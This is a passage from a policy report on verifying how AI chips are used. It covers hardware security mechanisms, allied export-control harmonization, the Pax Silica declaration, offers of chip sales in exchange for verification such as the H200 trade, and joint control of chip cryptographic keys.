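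Enclosures for AI chips were less mature. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, that had the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard for security hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but it was unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. They protect processors that do cryptography, and an enclosure for AI chips would have to let out far more heat. A company called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong.

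Researchers had begun testing sensors outside the chip on real hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that uses detailed power measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an NVIDIA H200 chip during training, inference (running a finished model) and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings include training hidden within a declared inference service, the kind of deception that treaty inspectors would need to detect. Monitoring a data centre with many thousands of chips would be much harder than testing one.

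The network gateway existed only as a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect faster hardware to close this gap and think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Progress appears to have been slower. The University of Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab expected to release its first design profile in late 2026 and support proof-of-concept systems later. Ansari cites an estimate that if chipmakers began developing on-chip mechanisms at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would come into wide use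 between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

States that wanted an agreement sooner would need a fallback for chips they could not verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off their chips if the available methods can't provide enough assurance about how the chips are being used. Inspectors or other approved checks would have to continually confirm that the chips stay off.

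## Aligning requirements among allied chip-producing states

Most chip factories are outside the United States, so overseeing production would need the consent of the governments that host them. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* cites an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 or more times before the finished product reaches its buyer. Washington can impose a mandate on American companies on its own, but it needs partners to check chips inside their borders and to cover chips that American companies didn't design.

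### Where a government could require a feature

| Point in the supply chain | Governments with authority | What they could require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | The mechanism itself, its keys and its firmware | Misses designers elsewhere, such as Huawei |
| Manufacturing | Taiwan, South Korea | No shipment of covered chips without the mechanism, and a count of every chip made | The factory builds what the designer specifies |
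| Chipmaking tools | Netherlands, Japan | Promises from the factories that buy the tools | A tool can't tell a covered chip from any other |
| Data centres | The host state | Checks as a condition of import, construction or power supply | Owners may build elsewhere |

The design stage is the natural place to start because only the designer can build in the keys and firmware. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods made in other countries if they are the direct product of American technology, software or equipment. An NVIDIA chip can therefore go from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre without entering the United States and still need an American licence.

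Manufacturers could supply an independent count of covered chips. If TSMC reported how many it had made for each customer, a designer or owner would find it much harder to hide some. South Korea has another source of influence because it produces the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Control over chipmaking tools provides the least precise leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced AI chips. The Netherlands could allow sales only to factories that promised to fit covered chips with the mechanism, but machines already installed would keep running. This approach is attractive because it could influence factories in countries that don't join an agreement.

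Host states matter even though they make few chips, because they can regulate any building on their territory. Singapore or the United Arab Emirates could require checks on chips that have been running there for years. The American mandate would not cover most of those chips unless they moved again. Host governments also control whether inspectors can enter.

### What allied laws allow

CSIS surveyed export-control law in the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China early in President Trump's second term. It found that the allies can generally put advanced chips and chipmaking tools on a national control list, even when no multilateral agreement covers them. The Netherlands did this in June 2023 under an article of EU law that lets member states act for reasons of public security. Japan used a 1949 trade law to control 23 types of equipment. The EU itself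 cannot require its members to control semiconductor technology.

An ally could use the same power for chip security by listing covered chips and refusing to license any that lacked an approved mechanism. Officials could attach this condition only if their country's law allowed it.

The allies' other powers are much weaker than America's. EU countries cannot restrict exports to a named company except through sanctions, and Japan's list of restricted users covers only organizations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military activities. The allies also lack America's broad controls on citizens who help build advanced chip factories in China, although Taiwan and South Korea restrict some of this work under other laws. No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

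Companies can avoid a purely territorial rule by moving production abroad. In 2019, Japan tightened licensing for certain chemicals sold to South Korea, and Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which defeated much of the rule's purpose. A company that wanted to sell AI chips without a security mechanism could try the same thing, but it would have fewer places to move to if several allies had matching rules. Harmonization can therefore achieve some of what extraterritorial law would, without any government claiming authority over another's companies.

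Weak laws only partly explain slow allied action. CSIS notes that Japan and the Netherlands imposed their 2023 controls under existing powers. It considers enforcement capacity and political willingness just as important.

### How existing instruments bind partners

| Instrument | Who has to agree | Time to take effect | If a partner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement lists | Every member, including Russia | About three years | Nobody's list changes |
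| 2023 understanding | United States, Japan and the Netherlands | 9 to 11 months after the American rule | The partner's companies keep selling |
| Foreign direct product rule | United States alone | As soon as Commerce issues a rule | American law applies anyway |
| MATCH Act, for chipmaking tools | United States alone, after a period for partners to act | A reported 150 days for partners to align | Probably wider American controls |
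| Pax Silica declaration | Each signer, measure by measure | No deadline reported | No automatic legal consequence |

The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, maintains common lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Members add items by consensus, usually once a year. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that a new or revised control takes three years on average and that Russia can block a proposal by itself. In 2024 a group of like-minded members began to coordinate controls without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar Minus One".

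The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document rules out measures directed against any particular state. This makes the arrangement a poor tool for keeping chips from China, but a mutual regime would need the same neutrality. Because China is not a member, the arrangement could more easily serve as a model for that regime's wording than as a place to negotiate it.

The 2023 understanding was faster and narrower. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and reportedly reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. Both governments announced their plans in March 2023. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September.

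Chinese factories used the interval to stock up. Their imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from Japan and the Netherlands. A long gap between the announcement and enforcement of a chip security rule would similarly encourage buyers to stock up on chips without the mechanism.

The deal also left gaps. Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, told the Senate that it did not stop Dutch and Japanese citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China, did not restrict named companies, and did not cover goods that China could use to build its own chipmaking equipment. Japanese and Dutch firms could still sell things that their American competitors could not.

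American rules on foreign products avoid these delays because they don't require other governments' agreement. The United States claimed authority over some of ASML's machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. In December 2024, the United States extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip. CSIS concludes that effectively every chip in the world counts, because the category includes chips made with American machines. The same update covered South Korean equipment and memory, with a possible exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls.

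The MATCH Act, another export-control bill in the defence package, would add a deadline to this kind of pressure, reportedly giving partners 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment. The obvious penalty for missing it is wider use of the foreign direct product rule.

Judging by the 2022 controls, 150 days seems very tight. The United States issued its controls on October 7, 2022, so a 150-day period would have ended on March 6, 2023. Japan needed about four more months to bring its controls into force, and the Netherlands about six. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026 and the period began at once, it would end in about May 2027. Adding a machine to a control list is also simpler than certifying a security mechanism, so a similar deadline for chip features would probably produce written promises before anyone had tested the hardware.

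### The Pax Silica declaration

Pax Silica is an American initiative, launched in December 2025, to coordinate the supply chains behind advanced AI. On November 15, 2026, ten governments signed its San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to the US State Department's list as reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

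Taiwan and the Netherlands, the governments with authority over TSMC and ASML, are missing from the list. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), in *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖*, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign later that week. It is unclear whether they did. A Chinese commentary published on November 25 still counted nine American partners, which is weak evidence that they had not. The Dutch signature would matter more than the Commission's because member states hold the power to control chip technology.

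The declaration covers two kinds of assets. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capacity whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. Signers also agree on a common framework for identifying these assets and call for stronger enforcement of national policies to protect them.

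It proposes five working groups, on:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of advanced AI across the economy
- supply chain cooperation
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
- security and resilience.

The security group would be the natural place to discuss a common chip security requirement, and the supply chain group could consider how to trace shipments, but neither could impose anything. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration creates no automatic trade bans, tariffs or treaty-like obligations, and specific measures depend on later decisions by the participants. The published accounts mention no chip security mechanism and no right for one signer to inspect chips in another's territory.

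Funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The most relevant project is the "Silicon Highway", a proposed platform that would start in Panama with up to $50 million in American funding. It would use cryptography to verify shipments and give approved cargo faster processing. The department has left applicants to propose the technical standards, which could make it hard to connect the platform to other countries' systems.

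### A procedure for harmonizing the rules

None of these instruments gives allies a way to rely on each other's chip checks. A workable procedure would have four parts, each depending on the one before.

1. **Common definition.** Every participant adopts the same formula and threshold for a covered chip and copies them into its own control list. Suppose Japan's threshold were a total processing performance of 4,800 and South Korea's were 6,000. A chip that scored 5,000 would then need the mechanism in one country and not in the other, and sellers would quickly notice. Officials should be able to update the figure by an agreed date without negotiating a new treaty.
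2. **Mutual recognition of tests.** A laboratory in one country tests a chip model against the common specification, and the others accept its certificate.
3. **Shared registry.** Each new chip gets an entry with its identifier, model, certificate and host country. Exporting and importing governments both record each shipment.
4. **Shared alerts.** A government that finds a failed check, a copied key or a flaw in a certified model tells the others within a fixed time.

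Mutual recognition would avoid much repeated testing. If four chipmakers each had to pass separate tests in ten countries, every generation of chips would need 40 test programmes, compared with four under mutual recognition. But chipmakers would then have a reason to choose the most lenient laboratory. Requiring certificates from two laboratories in different countries would reduce that risk and raise the total only to eight.

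Governments already accept each other's security certificates for other computer products under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Outside specially agreed product profiles, members accept these certificates only at fairly low levels of assurance. Governments are evidently more willing to trust a foreign laboratory with routine checks than with products that must withstand a capable attacker. Allies might likewise accept each other's certificates for smuggling controls but still insist on their own tests for a treaty.

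Most of the registry's value would come from comparing two countries' records of the same shipment. If Taiwan recorded 10,000 chips leaving for Singapore and Singapore recorded 9,400 arriving, officials would have 600 serial numbers to look for. A smuggler would have to corrupt the records in both countries to hide the difference.

A single database of chip locations would be a tempting target for spies. Each government could instead keep its own records and answer narrow questions from the others, such as whether a particular chip is registered there. Spotting patterns across countries would take longer, but a breach would expose only one country's data centres.

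Participating governments would need to agree on who receives an alert first. If a chip in Malaysia failed a check, for example, the Malaysian government could have a few days to investigate before the alert went to all participants. This would give the host government a role that the American reporting rule does not. Some alerts should go to all participants immediately. If the same chip identifier responded from two places at once, someone might have copied the chip's key, and other countries could be relying on the same certificate.

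The procedure would be a mutual regime among allies only if the United States registered its domestic chips too. Otherwise, its partners would be helping to enforce American export rules. Some partners might accept that to get better access to chips, but a rival would have little reason to join.

### Why an ally might refuse

The most direct objection concerns sovereignty. The US government has already claimed authority over machines made by a Dutch company. Under a shared mandate, a host state might have to let foreign officials or an American chipmaker monitor equipment in its own data centres. It would also depend on the chipmaker's keys. European doubts about the F-35 fighter show that close allies worry about American control through software.

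China could also retaliate economically against states that cooperate. As the Netherlands moved closer to American policy, China's ambassador there warned that his country "won't just swallow this". In January 2026 China imposed export controls on Japan. In the first two months, its exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43%, and rare earth shipments fell by 78%. CSIS does not attribute this to Japan's chip controls, but the figures show how much pressure Beijing can apply to a country that relies on its materials.

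Administrative delays can cost companies sales even when no country retaliates. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 54% said delays in export licensing had lost them business. An ally might reasonably ask whether certification would create another queue. A fixed deadline for decisions, with automatic acceptance of certificates from approved laboratories, would partly address that concern.

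Distrust of American motives may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. In 2025 the United States and China bargained over export controls in their trade dispute, and Washington agreed to allow licensed sales of NVIDIA's H20 chip to China. CSIS argues that allies now have cause to question the purpose of shared controls and to fear being left exposed if the United States reverses course. A government that angered Beijing by adopting a chip rule would be embarrassed if Washington then gave up the rule in a deal with China.

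Allies also have to consider extraterritorial rules from both the United States and China. In October 2025 China announced that it would regulate foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, then suspended the measure for a year as part of a truce. A Japanese or Korean manufacturer could one day need permission from both Washington and Beijing for the same sale.

A common procedure could ease some of these fears, particularly if no member could change the rules alone. But it could not protect a small country from Chinese retaliation. Allies would need to promise each other alternative supplies to do that, and the Pax Silica declaration's emphasis on diversified supply chains is a start.

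### O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace"

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe offered a broader bargain in *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 essay in the online publication Lawfare. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international oversight. O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies use their strong position in AI hardware to build a group with three commitments:

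- Members regulate the most advanced AI development in their own countries to reduce risks to public safety and global security.
- They share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out.
- They coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, for example through controls on AI hardware.

Chip security mechanisms would mainly support the third commitment, because controls on hardware work only if members know where the hardware has gone. The mechanisms could also make the second commitment easier to keep, since members could send chips to more countries if they could detect diversion.

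O'Keefe's proposal has an advantage over a pure export-control group, which asks partners to give up sales and offers them little beyond security. The proposal would also bind the leading country at home. A data centre host in the Gulf or South-East Asia would get access to AI and could see that American developers faced rules too.

That first commitment is also the most demanding for Washington. The Chip Security Act imposes no safety rules on American AI developers, and Pax Silica's working group on policy is meant to favour innovation. So far, Pax Silica resembles the third commitment and, for its members, part of the second. Without the first, a country outside the group could fairly see the arrangement as a way to preserve the members' lead.

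### A core that could grow or a club that rivals reject

Supporters of starting with allies can argue that a small group could agree on tests, find errors in the registry and learn how often compliant chips fail a check before facing a rival that might exploit the mistakes. The group would also control much of the supply that an outsider might want. Membership can change, too. India was not in Pax Silica's initial group, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but it signed the November declaration.

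The opposing view is that the group's purpose will put off China, the country whose membership matters most. The declaration does not name China, but its signers call themselves "aligned partners", and its references to economic coercion, non-market practices and hostile actors make it fairly clear that China is the target. A technical standard from this group would carry that association even if its content were entirely neutral.

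Beijing's response supports this worry. According to 金融界, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on November 16 that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), accused the signers of blockading the AI supply chain. It argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and drive customers away from the signers' companies, and that a few countries could not define AI governance for everyone.

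These statements responded to a plan for supply chains, so they are poor evidence of how China would answer a proposal for mutual checks. Both call for wider cooperation, which is easy to say. Still, they suggest that Beijing would reject an invitation to join a system whose rules others had already settled.

Wassenaar's history offers some support for each side. Its predecessor, COCOM, was a Cold War group through which Western allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar included Russia, so a wider group did replace an exclusive one. But this happened only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Russia's membership later gave it a veto. Allies could not count on a similar opening with China, or on a better result if one came.

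The two views conflict less if the allies keep their technical rules separate from their trade policy. They could put the chip definition, test methods and registry format in a separate document, open to any state that accepted the same checks on its domestic chips. China could then join the verification system without endorsing Pax Silica, and the allies could keep restricting exports in the meantime. They would have to leave some of the document open to amendment, though, because China is unlikely to sign a text it had no chance to change.

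## Offering chip sales in exchange for accepting verification

A chance to amend the text might not be enough to bring China into a verification system. Chinese companies want advanced chips that American export rules restrict, so the United States could offer to sell more of them, or better ones, to buyers that accept checks.

The offer loses value as China's own chips improve, and one side must keep its promise first. The closest recent case is the sale of NVIDIA's H200 to China, which stalled even though the United States asked for very little verification.

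### Five forms of the exchange

| Form | Who gives what first | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|
| Licence that requires a feature | The chipmaker builds in the feature and the buyer agrees to checks, then the government licenses the sale | The government refuses further licences, but the buyer keeps its chips |
| Exemption for chips with a feature | The chipmaker shows that the feature works, then the government stops requiring licences for that model | The government withdraws the exemption, which also hurts honest buyers |
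| Larger quota for certified chips | The chipmaker obtains a certificate, then each buyer may import more | The government revokes the certificate and the lower limit returns |
| Rented computing | The customer identifies itself and pays, then the provider grants access | The provider cuts off access and still has the chips |
| Treaty with access as the reward | Both governments open their chips to checks, and sales follow in stages | An agreed procedure suspends sales, and the buyer may respond by ending the checks |

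The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already restricted one export authorization to applicants that could verify their chips had stayed in the destination country, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. BIS listed ping-based checks as one way to do so.

The usual penalty for breaking such terms is losing the next licence. The operating licences that CNAS favours would carry a much tougher penalty, because a chip could stop working if its owner refused a legally required check. But the buyer would then depend on the seller for as long as it used the chips, and would presumably value them less.

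With an exemption, the chipmaker would not have to apply for a licence for each sale. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND worked on this idea in a January 2024 paper, whose abstract appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. They discussed two mechanisms that could limit how buyers use American-designed chips and examined how attackers might defeat them.

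BIS set a precedent in 2016 when it exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. The major American cloud providers now advertise services that comply. Securing chips is harder because the mechanism has to keep working even when the chip's owner wants to defeat it, whereas encryption protects data on the owner's behalf.

The quota proposal comes from Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Under the rule he wanted to amend, a firm in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of up to 1,700 NVIDIA H100 chips a year without a licence. Burga would cut this to 200 in countries where diversion seemed likely, such as Malaysia and Singapore, and restore the higher limit only for certified models. At about $25,000 a chip, the price his figures imply, certification would let each firm import another $37.5 million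 of chips a year without a licence.

The proposal would do the United States little harm if it failed, because it starts by taking away some of the access to chips that the old rule allowed. If a certified chip proved easy to tamper with, smugglers would have received no more chips than under that rule. Burga excluded China and Russia, however, because determined states might defeat the chips' security features. The proposal also relied on part of the AI Diffusion Rule, President Biden's worldwide system of chip limits, which President Trump scrapped in May 2025. According to Fudan University, BIS later considered basing licensing decisions on how much computing power a company wanted to buy, but withdrew the draft before issuing it.

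Renting gives the seller the most control after the deal begins. A provider can grant access by the hour and end it the same day without recovering any hardware. The customer takes more of the risk, because the provider might see sensitive data or cut off access without good cause.

American policy is moving towards restricting this option. BIS now limits some remote access to chips abroad, and the proposed Remote Access Security Act would go further. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, Commerce needs the law to secure its authority over cloud computing. The same authority would let Commerce offer conditional access, so the bill could be used to support a deal as well as to block access.

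Licences, exemptions, quotas and rentals put obligations only on the buyer. A treaty could put them on the seller too, as O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would. Better hardware could also reduce the need for trust. Aarne and Petrie describe flexHEG chips as able to make verifiable claims about their future behaviour as well as their past. A supplier could then sell chips with the agreed limits already in place.

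### A worked bargain

A buyer gains from the exchange if:

value of imported chips − cost of accepting checks > value of domestic chips

As an illustration, suppose imported chips are worth 100 to the buyer, domestic chips are worth 60, and the checks cost the buyer 30. After the checks, the imports are worth 70, which is 10 more than the domestic chips. If domestic chips improve until they are worth 75, the imports are worth 5 less than the domestic chips and the deal fails.

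| Case | Imports | Cost of checks | Domestic chips | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Better domestic chips | 100 | 30 | 75 | −5 |
| Better domestic chips, cheaper checks | 100 | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Better domestic chips, newer imports | 120 | 30 | 75 | 15 |

The seller can therefore save a failing deal by offering newer chips or by making the checks easier for the buyer to accept. Only the first gives up more of the seller's technological lead, which is a practical reason to design checks that reveal little and that no single government controls.

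The buyer also has to consider whether the seller will keep its word. Suppose it bears the full cost of the checks, and there is a probability p that the seller cancels before delivering anything. The buyer would then have to use domestic chips. Its expected surplus is:

100(1 − p) + 60p − 30 − 60 = 10 − 40p

A 25% risk of cancellation removes the whole gain. That is a serious problem for the United States because it has reversed its chip policy several times. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes recent American policy as "inconsistent and mercurial", with the president relaxing controls while Congress tries to tighten them.

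Smuggled chips also affect the calculation. If a buyer can get advanced chips without accepting checks, its alternative to the deal might be worth 70 instead of 60, which would eliminate the surplus. Better enforcement against smuggling can make the legal offer more attractive, so a national chip security mandate might help a later negotiation even if China dislikes it.

The simple version treats domestic and imported chips as substitutes, but a country short of computing power may want both. The alternative to an extra imported chip is then no chip at all, so the deal is worth more than the table shows. But a government may count something its companies don't, the harm to domestic chipmakers if customers buy foreign products. If it values that harm at 20, the starting surplus of 10 becomes a loss of 10, and the government would block a deal that the companies still want.

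### The H200 trade

Something close to that happened with the H200, an older NVIDIA chip that is still useful for training AI models. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. The bureau now considers each licence application for the H200 and similar chips individually, rather than presuming that it will deny them.

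Few of the many conditions involve verification after the sale. Exports of a chip model to China may not exceed half the computing power of that model's American sales, and they must not delay American orders. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening. It must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and certify that the chips are not for military use.

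An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before export. The Bureau of Industry and Security described these tests in its publicity as covering "performance and security", but the rule specifies only performance measurements. The rule doesn't require a location check or any other chip security mechanism.

Testing in the United States also allows the government to collect a 25% tariff, because the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to enter the country before going to China. The lawyers Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026) point out in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* that exports to China from outside the United States still face a presumption of denial.

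IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that the rule initially allowed sales of up to 900,000 chips. It calls the guidelines tough but the enforcement weak, because BIS would have "almost zero leverage" once the chips were in China. The buyer's main obligations begin only after it has the chips. The H200 has no kill switch, and a company that had bought hundreds of thousands of chips at once might not care about losing the next licence. BIS would also struggle to notice a breach, such as a prohibited customer using the chips remotely.

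China bought slowly even on these terms. Early in 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions. By May, the United States had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

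James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. China was issuing its own import licences case by case. Most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, but the American rule presumes that licences will be denied for Chinese companies' data centres in most other countries.

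That may help explain why chips were waiting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who put the stock at about 600,000 in early November. Several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips in recent months. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced on November 17, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China.

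The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of these products to China for the quarter ending October 25. At $30,000 a chip, the price that IAPS's tariff estimate implies, that is about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Kessler's testimony makes it unlikely that many had arrived before the quarter began. Perhaps most of the stock did not yet count as sold, or the sources overstated the number.

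Reports attribute China's caution more often to concern about depending on American technology than to fear of American tracking. Fear of tracking can't fully explain it, because China held back large imports of the H200 even though the H200 rule required no location check. A compulsory check would probably still revive Chinese suspicions. CSIS recounts that China questioned NVIDIA about back doors in the weaker H20 only weeks after the Trump administration had allowed its sale again.

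This result is discouraging for an exchange based on verification. If Beijing would not accept large numbers of H200s on light terms, it would probably want a better chip or some other benefit before accepting stricter terms.

The Information reported, according to AsiaOne, that Chinese officials were willing to approve limited H200 purchases for training but wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running finished models. Many proposed AI agreements would also limit training. Offering chips for declared training centres would therefore fit China's industrial policy better than offering general access, and would put the checks where they matter most for a treaty.

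Chinese companies can also import chips without accepting the H200 conditions. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with export rules. The cards' combined list price was over $35 billion. As long as buyers can get useful chips below the control threshold, an offer of chips in exchange for verification has to be good enough to compete with them.

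### The Trump-Xi talks and the AI Overwatch Act

The American permission to sell H200 chips to China came out of trade negotiations and followed a 2025 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The two presidents' meetings in 2026 left the permission in place but did not get sales going. Faisal reported that in early December the United States still allowed H200 sales case by case, but NVIDIA was not making any. The talks also did not make the arrangement mutual, since the American conditions apply to the exporter and its Chinese customers and give China no right to check chips in the United States.

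Congress may soon limit what the president can offer. Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. The ban would last at least 18 months, so if it began in December 2026, it would run until at least June 2028.

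Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, so the ban would remove the most obvious way to improve an offer for which China has already shown little enthusiasm. The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips and target Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. A buyer deciding whether to accept permanent checks would have to consider that Congress might stop its next delivery.

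The ban could still help American negotiators. They can't trade away a restriction that nobody expects to last, and a statute is harder to abandon than a Commerce rule. They could offer to seek an exception for chips under agreed checks once the 18 months were over. China would have to believe Congress would agree, so the offer would be much stronger if the law set out the conditions for an exception.

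### Objections and replies

A government can stop future exports, but it can't easily retrieve chips that are already in a rival's territory. Selling the chips in instalments helps less than one might expect.

If the illustrative bargain is divided into ten equal deliveries, each gives the buyer a surplus of 1 after checks that cost 3. If the deliveries come quickly, nearly all the cost of the checks still lies ahead. A buyer that ends the checks after the second delivery then saves 6 on the chips it already has but gives up a future surplus of 8. After the third delivery, it would save 9 and give up only 7, so it does better by breaking the deal with less than a third of the chips in hand.

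Halving the cost of the checks would make the deal last longer. Each delivery would then bring a surplus of 2.5, and the buyer would not gain from a breach until after the seventh delivery. Regular sales of newer chips would also help, because the buyer would always have another delivery to lose. Otherwise the seller needs to rent out computing or use operating licences, both of which give it continuing power over the buyer.

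**Chinese-made chips would escape the checks.** A government planning a secret project would naturally use these unchecked chips. IAPS cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress that China can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 chips a year from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If China imported 900,000 H200s in one year and accepted checks on all of them, the checks would cover 60% to 80% of the chips it added. But Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve fewer than 200,000 in total, which would lower coverage to between about 25% and 47%.

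A partial system could still be useful if imported chips were much better for training, or if its purpose was to test the checks. But it would be inadequate for verifying a national limit, which would require China to open its domestic chips to inspection too. That would be a much larger concession than accepting checks on imports, and China would reasonably expect the same access to American chips in return. Chip sales would then be only part of what the United States offered, and the exchange would have become a treaty.

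**Chips may not be a lasting source of leverage.** Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations have overestimated what controlling hardware can achieve. It says that smugglers get around the controls, developers can improve AI without more computing power, and countries also compete on how quickly they put AI to use. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than its American rivals.

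This is a good argument against relying on export controls alone, which is Chatham House's main target. It is a weaker argument against offering chip sales in exchange for verification, because better algorithms make imported chips more useful as well as domestic ones. If better algorithms doubled the value of both in the illustration, to 200 and 120, the surplus would rise from 10 to 50. The deal fails when domestic chips catch up with imports, or when extra computing power stops being worth much.

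Neither had clearly happened by late 2026. AsiaOne reports that the H200 had capabilities that Chinese alternatives had yet to match. One of its sources said a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China in late October, about three times the price a year earlier. Companies evidently still wanted the chips badly. But Chinese chips could catch up, which affects when to make the offer.

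**Governments should not trade away security controls.** Critics argue that if a chip is dangerous in a rival's hands, no promise of inspections makes it safe to sell. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accuses Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". Trading could also encourage China to create disputes to win concessions, and would add to allies' doubts about American motives.

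Supporters of an exchange can reply that the United States has already traded this control for less. IAPS estimates that the H200 tariff would raise at most $6.75 billion. Kessler defended the policy, arguing that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubted that it would work. They found that the sales would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but apparently would not change China's effort to replace American chips. Verification would at least have given the United States information it could not otherwise get.

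But a bad trade in the past doesn't justify another one. The critics have a strong case where a buyer could do serious harm before inspectors found a breach. Their case is weaker for chips that China can nearly match or already gets through smugglers, since withholding those protects less. But China also has the least reason to accept checks in exchange for these chips.

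## Transferring cryptographic keys to joint control

If China opened its domestic chips to inspection in exchange for inspection of American ones, each side would still depend on cryptographic keys held by the other's chipmakers. Under joint control, nobody could use the most powerful keys unless several states took part. Cryptographers have known for decades how to arrange this. It is harder to take control away from a company that has held the keys since it made the chips.

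### Five keys and the power each gives

| Key | What its holder can do | Options after manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Sign as one particular chip | Supplement it with a certificate from a new authority |
| Certificate authority | Certify any chip as genuine, including a false one | Replace it in every verifier, and share control of the new one |
| Firmware signing | Choose the software that decides what a chip does and reports | Replace it if the chip has spare key slots; otherwise only supplement it |
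| Verifier | Sign the verdict on a chip's report | Replace it at any time, or give each state its own |
| Operating licence, if the chip needs one | Keep a chip running or let it stop | Usually replace or share it through a firmware update |

Nobody should share a device identity key, because anyone with a copy could impersonate the chip. The certificate authority's key is much easier to move to joint control. Verifiers check certificates against a public key stored in their own software, so the parties could switch to a joint authority without changing the chips. The new authority would have to check that the chips it certified were genuine, perhaps by comparing them with factory records.
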